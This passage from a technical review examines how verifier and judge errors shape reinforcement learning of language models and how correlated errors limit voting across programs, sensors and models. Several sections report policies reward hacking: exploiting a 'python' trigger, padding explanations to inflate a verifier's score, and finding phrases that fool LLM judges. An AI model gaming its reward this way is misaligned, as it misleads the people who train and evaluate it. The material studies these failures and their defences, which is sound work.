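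Reversing the verdicts on single responses at random did more harm than reversing whole groups. At a 10% error rate, Qwen3's best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 for clean training. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain this. When all eight responses are correct, reversing the whole group leaves their rewards equal, so the group has no effect on training. Reversing one verdict gives that response an advantage of −2.6 and the others +0.4, so the model learns to avoid a correct response. Lv and colleagues had expected errors on single responses to have little effect on final performance. The evidence against this is limited, because Plesner and colleagues ran most of these comparisons only once or twice.

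Both studies drew their errors at random, so the policy could not learn to exploit them. Zhang tested errors that a real verifier makes every time. Zhang trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 programming tasks, one with the original tests, about three per task, and the other with about a hundred extra tests per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but the two copies differed by only 0.2 points on held-out tasks. In an analysis planned in advance, the likely loss was below 0.75 points.

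Persistent false positives therefore did almost no harm here, even though nearly half of the falsely rewarded programs contained real bugs. The share of false positives was already at its long-run level in the first few training steps. The untrained model made the same mistakes, which suggests that training rewarded existing errors without introducing new ones. Zhang limits this conclusion to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short training runs.

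*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. Zhu and Kang replaced the correct answers to mathematics problems with wrong answers that the model itself had given. When every answer was wrong, accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower than after training on correct answers, and no better than when they rewarded only the format of the answer. Earlier work had reported smaller losses, but Zhu and Kang found that about 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in that work's data were right. In a database-query task, real annotation mistakes lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 points.

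Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies for *Checking the Checkers*, think most of these conflicts disappear once the studies are sorted by type of error. Random errors mainly slow learning. Wrong answer keys reduce accuracy gradually, by 1.5 points when 10% are wrong and 9.8 when all are. False positives that the policy can reliably trigger cause plateaus and collapses. The amount of training explains some of the remaining differences, because slower learning lowers final accuracy if training stops early. One study with a fixed training budget found losses of up to 30.7 points from purely random errors, partly because it left out a standard safeguard against large updates.

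This explanation fits the main results, but the evidence for it is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy used a Qwen model. The explanation also does not account for why Zhang's persistent false positives were harmless while the "python" trigger was harmful, even though both reward the same mistake every time.

### One wrong answer accepted on many questions

A wrong program that passes Zhang's tests usually passes them on only one task, while "python" works on every question. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) isolated this difference in an experiment small enough to calculate exactly. A tiny language model learned the 64 products of two numbers from 2 to 9, and its possible answers were the 100 two-digit strings from 00 to 99. For each question, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer, so the false positive rate stayed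 the same. The experiment varied only how many questions shared the same accepted wrong answer, from one to all 64.

Before training, the share of false rewards (the chance that a rewarded answer is wrong, averaged over questions) was about 0.128. With training, it fell to 0.025 when each question had its own wrong answer, and ended at 0.160 when all questions shared one. True accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second. The share of false rewards would not have changed if training had made all accepted answers more likely by the same factor.

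The cause is that all the questions use the same parameters. Suppose the verifier accepts "17" on some questions and rejects it on others. When the model answers "17" where the verifier accepts it, training makes "17" more likely on other questions too. When the verifier rejects it, training makes it less likely everywhere. Let V be the share of all answers that pass, and u the share of questions on which "17" passes. An accepted answer has an advantage of 1 − V and a rejected one has −V, so if the model gives "17" equally often on every question, the average push is

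u × (1 − V) − (1 − u) × V = u − V

The answer "17" therefore tends to spread if the share of questions on which it passes exceeds the overall pass rate. If it passes on half the questions, the push is +0.2 when 30% of answers pass and −0.4 when 90% do, so the same mistake can spread early in training and fade later. A mistake that passes on every question has u = 1, so its push is never negative. The formula does not include the verifier's overall false positive rate.

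The formula is only a rough guide because it omits other influences of similar size. It also needs adjusting when the model gives a wrong answer mostly on questions where the verifier accepts it. Few questions then reduce the answer's probability during training, so u should be weighted by how often the model gives that answer on each question.

To check that shared parameters were responsible, Li, Pandey and Chen gave each question its own copy of the same trained network and let the copies learn separately. With shared parameters, each doubling of the number of questions that accepted the same wrong answer raised the share of false rewards by 0.021. With separate copies, the increase was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. When all 64 questions accepted the same wrong answer, the separate copies still reached 95.9% accuracy.

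The increase with sharing appeared at every step size for which training was stable, and with three different training methods. Whether false rewards end above or below their starting level is less certain. The 0.160 average comes from ten runs that ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, half of which ended below the starting level. With steps three times as large, all ten runs ended well above it, and the average rise was 0.60. With the largest steps, a wrong answer spread even when it was accepted on only one question.

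In this small model, how widely the classifier accepted a mistake mattered more than how many mistakes it accepted. Li, Pandey and Chen suggest that this may explain why Zhang's task-specific errors did not spread while other policies learned to cheat, but nobody has yet measured u for a full-sized language model. Li, Pandey and Chen also planted the wrong answers in the model before training, so their experiment does not show how easily a policy finds such a mistake by itself.

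### Correcting for known error rates

If a designer knows both error rates, there is a simple correction for random errors:

corrected reward = (verdict − a) ÷ (1 − a − b)

If the classifier accepts 20% of wrong responses (a = 0.2) and rejects 10% of correct ones (b = 0.1), the correction turns a "yes" into a reward of 1.14 and a "no" into −0.29. A correct response then earns 1 on average and a wrong one earns 0, as with a perfect verifier. GRPO would cancel this correction when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so designers apply the correction after that step. The correction restores the size of the signal but also amplifies the noise, and it becomes unusable as a + b approaches 1. In the studies that *Checking the Checkers* covers, one method of this kind gained 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers and another gained up to 6.7.

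Correcting the reward based only on the classifier's verdict does not help with systematic errors. A wrong response containing "python" gets the same "yes" as a correct response, so both get the same corrected reward. When Zhu and Kang trained on data in which half the answers were the model's own mistakes, a correction of this type did no better than ordinary GRPO.

### Looking for mistakes that the policy repeats

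An audit of the policy's outputs can find the errors that rate correction misses. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted which tasks would later give false rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would have removed about half of the false rewards.

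Counting errors shows where false rewards will occur but not how much harm they will do. Li, Pandey and Chen trained a model with a verifier that accepted two wrong answers on each of 64 questions. One was accepted on all 64 questions, and the other only on that question. Removing the shared answer led to 98.7% accuracy, while removing the 64 separate ones led to 90.9%, although each repair removed 64 false positives. With larger training steps, the difference grew from 8 percentage points to 38. A designer with limited time should therefore group the accepted mistakes by type and start with the types that the verifier accepts on the most questions.

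The audit can only find the types of mistake that its test cases include. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request, where they could calculate the true quality of every explanation. One faulty verifier checked whether the reasons given were sufficient but not whether they were all relevant. The policy learned to pad its explanations, citing eight factors where three mattered. The verifier's score reached 0.94 while true quality fell from 0.73 to 0.67. An audit before training had shown that this verifier ranked the worse of two explanations higher 21% of the time and tended to score too high. Such results predicted the type of failure for each verifier they tested. But the test explanations included padded ones, so the designers had already thought of this exploit.

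A judge retrained to fix known errors can still be fooled in other ways. In one study in *Checking the Checkers*, retraining a judge on phrases known to fool it cut false positives during training from an average of 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse. A new search then found other phrases that fooled the retrained judge 9% to 31% of the time.

### Adding true labels during training

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a training program can't in general detect false rewards using only the verdicts it has already collected. Suppose the verifier always accepts two responses, A and B, but only A is correct. The training record would be the same if only B were correct. An update that favours A is right in the first case and wrong in the second, and further verdicts from the same verifier can't distinguish the two. The proof also applies to methods that keep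 the policy close to its starting point, because they hold back good changes along with bad ones.

Rising rewards can hide a decline in the agent's responses. Suppose the share of responses that pass rises from 50% to 80%, while the share of passing responses that are wrong rises from 10% to 50%. The reward rises by 30 percentage points, but correct responses that pass fall from 45% to 40% of all responses.

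Their remedy is to audit some accepted responses for correctness and add a correction to each update based on the results. If the correction is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's push towards accepted errors, it makes those errors less likely and correct responses more likely. In a test on a language model, the correction reversed a decline in correctness that the verifier's rewards had caused. This remedy addresses systematic false positives directly, but the guarantee holds only for the current policy, so the audits have to continue as the policy changes.

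Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler version, replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one on some steps. When they did this on every tenth step, most of the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse took a perfect verifier on every second step. In most cases the policies kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer, so the only training signal came from the perfect verifier.

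### Held-out checks

A less expensive way to use true labels is to score the policy at intervals on separate problems and stop training when the score falls. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a small language-model judge, the score on held-out problems peaked early at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising. A designer who watched only the rewards would have kept the worse model. Stopping early limits the damage, but a better verifier would have achieved more. In the same experiment, training with a larger judge led to a score of 0.871.

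The warning sign is a falling held-out score. A gap between training reward and held-out score is not enough, since Zhang's original tests inflated the reward with no measurable harm. The check should also allow several attempts per problem. After training on wrong answers, Zhu and Kang's model beat the untrained one on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when both had several. The held-out verifier must not share the training verifier's weakness. *Checking the Checkers* reports a policy whose outputs fooled both the training judge and the judge used for the final evaluation.

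### Averaging repeated verdicts

A designer might also query the verifier several times about each response and use the average verdict as the reward. If the verifier accepts a response with probability v, averaging keeps the expected reward at v and reduces the random variation around it. This helps when errors are random, because with enough queries every correct response gets a reward close to 1 − b and every wrong one gets a reward close to a. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then restores the full signal. But training already averages over thousands of responses, so much of this variation would have cancelled out anyway.

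Lasting harm comes from errors in v itself, which averaging repeated verdicts does not remove. If "python" always passes, v is 1 and the average of a hundred verdicts is also 1, so training on the average rewards the policy for writing "python" as much as training on a single verdict does.

A majority vote changes the expected reward, sometimes for the worse. Suppose "python" passes 80% of the time, independently on each query. With a majority of three verdicts it passes 90% of the time, which is more than Qwen could earn by solving the problems. Requiring all three verdicts to be "yes" would lower this to 51%, close to the level at which neither model exploited the trigger, but the verifier would reject more correct responses. If the trigger works every time, neither rule changes its reward.

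## Adding different classifiers, sensors or models

Repeating a query does not remove a classifier's persistent errors, so a designer may add a second source, such as another sensor, a model from another company or a program by another team. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss one obstacle in 10,000. Multiplying these rates gives the correct rate at which both miss the same obstacle, one in 100 million, only if the scanner does no worse than usual on the obstacles that the camera misses. If the scanner misses one in twenty of those, both sensors miss one obstacle in 200,000, which is 500 times as often.

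### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers faced this question in the 1980s, when some aircraft and railway systems already ran separately written programs side by side and compared their outputs. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write the same program, which read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone from one specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new random inputs and checked the outputs against a separate, heavily tested program.

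Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average was 702 failures per million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Programs from different universities also failed together. One program from California failed on all 323 inputs where one from Virginia failed. If their failures had been independent, they would probably never have coincided.

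Many of the shared mistakes were gaps in reasoning. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student checked for only one of these values. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

Voting would still have helped. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that, if three of the programs are picked at random, at least two of them fail on about 37 inputs per million. That rate is 19 times lower than the average single program's, but if failures were independent, it would be about one per million, more than 600 times lower than the single program's. Knight and Leveson conclude that voting systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but they don't rule out using them. Their evidence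 comes from one small application and mostly inexperienced programmers, although the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Some supporters of the technique criticised the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misstating what the study did.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Imagine everyone who might have written the program, and let f be the share of them whose program fails on a given input. The calculation is then the one behind ρ, with programmers in place of queries and f in place of 1 − q. For two programs picked at random,

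probability that both fail = average of f² = (average of f)² + variance of f

The first term is what the joint failure rate would be if failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty raises the joint failure rate above that level.

The effect can be large when failures are rare. Suppose 99% of inputs never cause a failure, and each of the other 1% causes one program in ten to fail. The average program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in a million inputs, but in this example they do so once in 10,000.

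In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and the designer wants a majority vote that fails less than once in a billion. Five programs would be enough if failures were independent, but seventeen are needed if difficulty varies across inputs as the example assumes. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in practice, so the example shows only how large the effect could be. As with repeated queries, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong on inputs where more than half of programs fail.

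A later paper, *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extends the model to programs developed by different methods, which may find different inputs hard. With f for one method and g for the other,

probability that both fail = (average of f) × (average of g) + covariance of f and g

The covariance can be negative, in which case the two programs fail together less often than independence predicts.

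The same formula applies to sensors. Suppose the doorway robot drives through only if its camera and a second sensor both say "clear". As before, the camera is always wrong on 6% of blocked doorways and wrong 4.26% of the time on the rest. The second sensor has the same error rates, but it may be weak on different doorways:

| Blocked doorways that always fool the second sensor | Both sensors wrongly say "clear" |
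|---|---|
| The same 6% that fool the camera | 6.2% |
| 6% unrelated to the camera's | 1.0% |
| A different 6%, with no overlap | 0.7% |

The second sensor is 90% accurate in every row. Its value depends on how well it does on the doorways that fool the camera, which its overall accuracy doesn't measure. The extra check also makes the robot turn away from clear doorways more often. If the sensors' errors overlap on clear doorways as they do on blocked ones, the share of clear doorways it turns away from rises from 10% to between 14% and 19%.

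### How similar language models are

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models, mainly through their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. On a question with four options, wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. Models that shared a provider or an architecture had more correlated errors, but larger and more accurate models also made highly correlated errors when they shared neither. Upgrading two models may therefore make each one more accurate but less useful as a check on the other.

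In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, while human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because an event that nobody could foresee causes an error in every forecast. Even so, three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones.

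The nine models mentioned earlier, which were worth about two votes, came from seven model families. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, they judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. The people's majority label counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On three other tasks, the best model beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, although a designer would need labelled items to know which model was best.

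Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. The three pairs with the most similar errors were all from different companies, and a panel of the best judge from each family was worth 1.9 votes. Removing one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. People disagreed about many of these items, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings, but the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

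In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether cleverer ways of combining answers could substitute for a verifier. They asked five open models yes-or-no questions from four sets, sampling each model 25 times per question at each of two temperatures. Besides majority voting, they tried weighting answers by the models' stated confidence and choosing the answer that was more popular than the models had predicted. None of their five rules consistently beat a single answer, and none did better than chance on questions about future events.

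They also gave the models 10,000 strings of random characters, each with an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, yet some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with correlations as high as 0.35. Shared factual knowledge can't explain this agreement, so models may tend to choose the same answers even on questions where they have learned none of the same facts.

### Fourteen systems and the same 141 mistakes

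Errors that all models share are especially worrying in agents, because an agent makes a long series of choices. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested fast models that choose an agent's next action from a list without writing out their reasoning. Each test item gave the agent's goal, its history and the available actions. Separate questions checked whether the model had understood the situation, such as what the agent was carrying or whether its last action had worked.

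Fourteen of the systems chose correctly on more than half of the 19,663 items. On 141 items, all fourteen answered every factual question correctly and still chose a wrong action. When Li, Krishnan and Padman shuffled each system's errors among similar items, the expected number of these shared failures was zero. A slower reasoning model, GPT-6.1, chose correctly on 40% of the 141, compared with 88% of all items. A different kind of model therefore recovered some of the shared failures, but it was much less reliable on the items where the others all failed.

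Two features of the study probably exaggerate the overlap. Six of the fourteen systems are versions of one open model, Qwen3.8-27B, so the study compares far fewer than fourteen separate models. Some answer keys were also too strict. In the simulated environments, 5% to 42% of the actions marked wrong, depending on the system, were as good as the best available action. An overly strict key can make every system appear to fail on the same item, so the 141 may include many such items.

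### When every source fails at once

A majority vote has to return an answer that some member gave. The same is true of a router, a program that decides which model should answer each question. If every model is wrong, the vote or router is wrong too. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses this to calculate the most that combining models can achieve. Call the share of questions on which every model fails the all-fail rate. Accuracy can't exceed 1 minus this rate, so the largest possible gain over the best single model is

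best model's error rate − all-fail rate

In the Colombian law test, at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the all-fail rate was 1.6% and the largest possible gain was 7.9 points, but the majority vote lost 6.2 points.

Designers often measure the correlation between pairs of models instead, which doesn't determine the all-fail rate. Suppose models A and B answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong half the time, independently of the other. There are several ways for a third model, C, to be wrong half the time and independent of A and of B separately:

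| C is wrong | All three fail | Highest possible accuracy | Accuracy of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| When exactly one of A and B is wrong | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| At random | 12.5% | 87.5% | 50% |
| When A and B are both right or both wrong | 25% | 75% | 75% |

Every pair of models has an error correlation of zero in all three rows. In the first row, the models are never all wrong, but two of them are wrong on three quarters of the questions, which makes the vote wrong on those questions. In the last row, all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions and exactly one is wrong on the rest, so the vote is right whenever at least one model is. The all-fail rate therefore limits a vote's accuracy but doesn't predict it, so a designer has to measure both on the same questions.

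Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 MATH-500 problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, an all-fail rate of 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between each pair of models predicted 2.3%. Such predictions were accurate for two models but became increasingly too low as Chen added more. This is probably because nearly every model fails on the same few problems, which barely affect pairwise correlations but account for most of the all-fail rate in a large group.

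With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. Grading errors may also have raised the measured rate, because a problem with a faulty answer key looks like one that all 67 models failed. Chen had regraded every answer after finding that the first automatic grader misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 points.

Question format also affects how often every model fails. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. When Chen gave models 79 questions from the same set without the answer options, every model failed on 10 of them. In a group this large, at least one model will often guess the right option by luck. These lucky guesses lower the all-fail rate, but they don't help a router choose the model that guessed correctly.

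Routers captured little of the available gain. In a group of 15 models, the best was right on 92.3% of a mixed set of questions, and choosing the right model for each question would have raised this to 96.7%. The best of four routers captured 9% of this difference, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Another router, a language model given a description of each candidate's strengths, sent every question to the same model.

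Chen also tested majority votes by all 455 possible groups of three from these 15 models. On average, the vote was 10 points less accurate than the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on the mixed set, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. But when the three models were about equally accurate, they beat three samples from the single best model by an average of 2.7 points. A second model is therefore most useful when it is about as accurate as the first and makes different mistakes, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that such pairs become harder to find as models improve.

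### Shared faults in fleets and research

A fleet of robots can share a fault even if each robot has its own sensors. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo car approached from behind and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

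According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with the US road safety regulator, the software could wrongly predict the motion of a vehicle towed in this way. All 444 vehicles in the recall had the fault, and Waymo updated them between 20 December and 12 January.

Waymo describes such an encounter as exceptionally rare. But once the first car hit the pickup, a second collision was no longer unlikely, because the truck was still on the road and every Waymo car nearby had the same software. Squaring the small probability of one collision would have badly underestimated the risk of two. The fault was in predicting motion, so an extra sensor feeding the same prediction software might not have prevented either collision.

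Research results can also be correlated. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on whether the next AI system is safe to use. The final safety assessment would combine many results, which may share an assumption, a method or a flawed measurement. If the assessors treat these results as independent, they can become far too confident even when no single result is wrong.

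Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten are misleading would be one in ten billion. But suppose they all assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, and there is a 5% chance that this assumption is false and makes them all misleading. The chance that all ten are misleading is then at least 5%, and adding a hundred more studies with the same assumption would not bring the chance that all of them are misleading below 5%.

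Human researchers also share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI agents, because copies of one model have the same training and can produce a much larger body of evidence, in which shared weaknesses are harder to spot. They don't measure how often such research goes wrong, but the evidence that language models share mistakes makes their argument more plausible.

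### Choosing a second source

Adding a different type of sensor is the most direct way to avoid a physical cause of error. Glare that blinds a camera may not affect a laser scanner, and a dark surface that returns little laser light may be easy for a camera to detect. The designer needs to check that the sensors' errors have different causes. Different sensors can still fail together if they share surroundings or mountings. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a system with triple backup. Shared software can also cause sensors to fail together, as the Waymo collisions suggest.

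Two sources can also be useful without a vote if the agent can respond safely when they disagree. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled part of the wing, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. In a Swedish railway system, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. These designs need backup procedures or a safe way to stop, and they don't protect against both programs making the same mistake.

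For language models, the obvious choice is to add a model with different training data. Designers rarely know what data a model was trained on, and coming from a different company is weak evidence that the data differ, but they can measure how much the models' errors overlap on their own task. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* calculates that halving the average correlation between judges would raise the panel's value from 2.2 to 3.5 effective votes, but it doesn't identify a group of models with correlation that low. Panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same items, though this comparison favours people because their majority vote also determined the correct answers.

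A different method of checking can help even if the model stays the same. Li, Krishnan and Padman built 1,200 situations in which explicit rules determined the right action. Jev chose correctly in 79.1% of them, but when a short program applied the rules to Jev's own answers about the facts, the result was correct 99.6% of the time. This only works when somebody can write down the rules. In ordinary agent tasks, most of the fast systems improved by only 3 to 7 points when they received correct answers to the factual questions.

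### Combining votes when errors are correlated

Another option is to keep the same sources and combine their answers using a model of how their errors are related. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) does this with an Ising model, which physicists use to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet tend to line up. Here, each judge has a tendency to say yes or no, and each pair of judges has a number for how strongly they tend to agree or disagree. These numbers can differ depending on whether the true answer is yes or no.

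Suppose two judges each say yes half the time, whatever the truth is. They give the same answer on 90% of items where the truth is no and on 20% where it is yes. Two yes answers then have probability 0.45 if the truth is no and 0.10 if it is yes, so they multiply the odds of no by 4.5. A method that assumes independence would leave the odds unchanged, and a majority vote would choose yes. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that the gap between a method that assumes independence and the best method can persist however many judges there are. In their extreme case, the method that assumes independence does no better than always choosing the more common label, while the best method's error rate approaches zero.

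They tested the approach with about ten language-model judges on three tasks. The comparison method was a weighted vote that assumes independence.

| Task | Weighted vote | Ising model, same links for yes and no | Ising model, different links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of search results | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxic content | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Quality of summaries | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

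These gains of 6 to 10 points are large, but the comparison leaves out the best single judge, which often beat the panel in other studies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found much smaller gains from smarter voting. Its most effective stable method closed only 11% of the gap between a panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy it would have had if its errors were independent. The paper didn't test an Ising model, but another method that used the correlations closed 21% of the gap on one task and did worse than a simple vote on another.

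The Ising approach needs enough data to estimate every link. For ten judges, the version that lets the links differ has 110 numbers to estimate, far fewer than the 2,046 in a full description but many more than the 20 needed if the judges are treated as independent. The simpler version did slightly better on the summary task, which suggests that the extra detail isn't always worthwhile.

The method also learns without true labels, by alternately guessing the answers and fitting the links. This avoids expensive labelling, but a mistake that all the judges share can look like a correct consensus, so a designer should check the result on some items with known answers.

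### When failure probabilities may be multiplied

For any two sources, independent or not,

probability that both fail = probability that the first fails × probability that the second fails when the first has failed

The usual mistake is to replace the last factor with the second source's overall failure rate without checking that the two match. To check, a designer has to run both sources on the same items and measure how often the second also fails on the ones the first gets wrong. The two-query test works here too, with one query to each source.

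In the camera and scanner example, multiplying the overall rates assumes that the scanner misses only one in 10,000 of the obstacles the camera misses. To support this with 95% confidence, a test would need about 30,000 camera misses, with the scanner detecting the obstacle each time. The camera misses one obstacle in 10,000, so the test would need about 300 million obstacles. Showing that the scanner misses no more than 1% of what the camera misses would take about 300 such camera misses, or three million obstacles. That result would support a joint failure rate of at most one in a million.

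A tester can collect camera misses faster by seeking out glare, fog and other difficult conditions. The tester then has to reweight the results unless each condition accounts for the same share of the camera's misses as in real use. With three or more sources, the tester should count how often all of them fail together, because pairwise tests can miss correlations that involve all of them.

Testing can't confirm the lowest failure rates designers sometimes want. Knight and Leveson estimated that their million tests represented about twenty years of operation. Even a million tests without a joint failure would only show that the joint failure rate is below about three in a million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical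 software needs. They also consider the subjective arguments for independence too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

Without a joint test, the only safe upper limit on how often the two sources fail together is the failure rate of the more reliable one, since they can't fail together more often than either one fails. For the camera and scanner, that limit is one in 10,000, the same as for the camera alone. Evidence that two sources' failures have different physical causes is a good reason to expect a lower rate, but it doesn't show how much lower. Any measured rate applies only to the versions tested, because an update that gives both sources the same new software or training data can introduce a shared fault.
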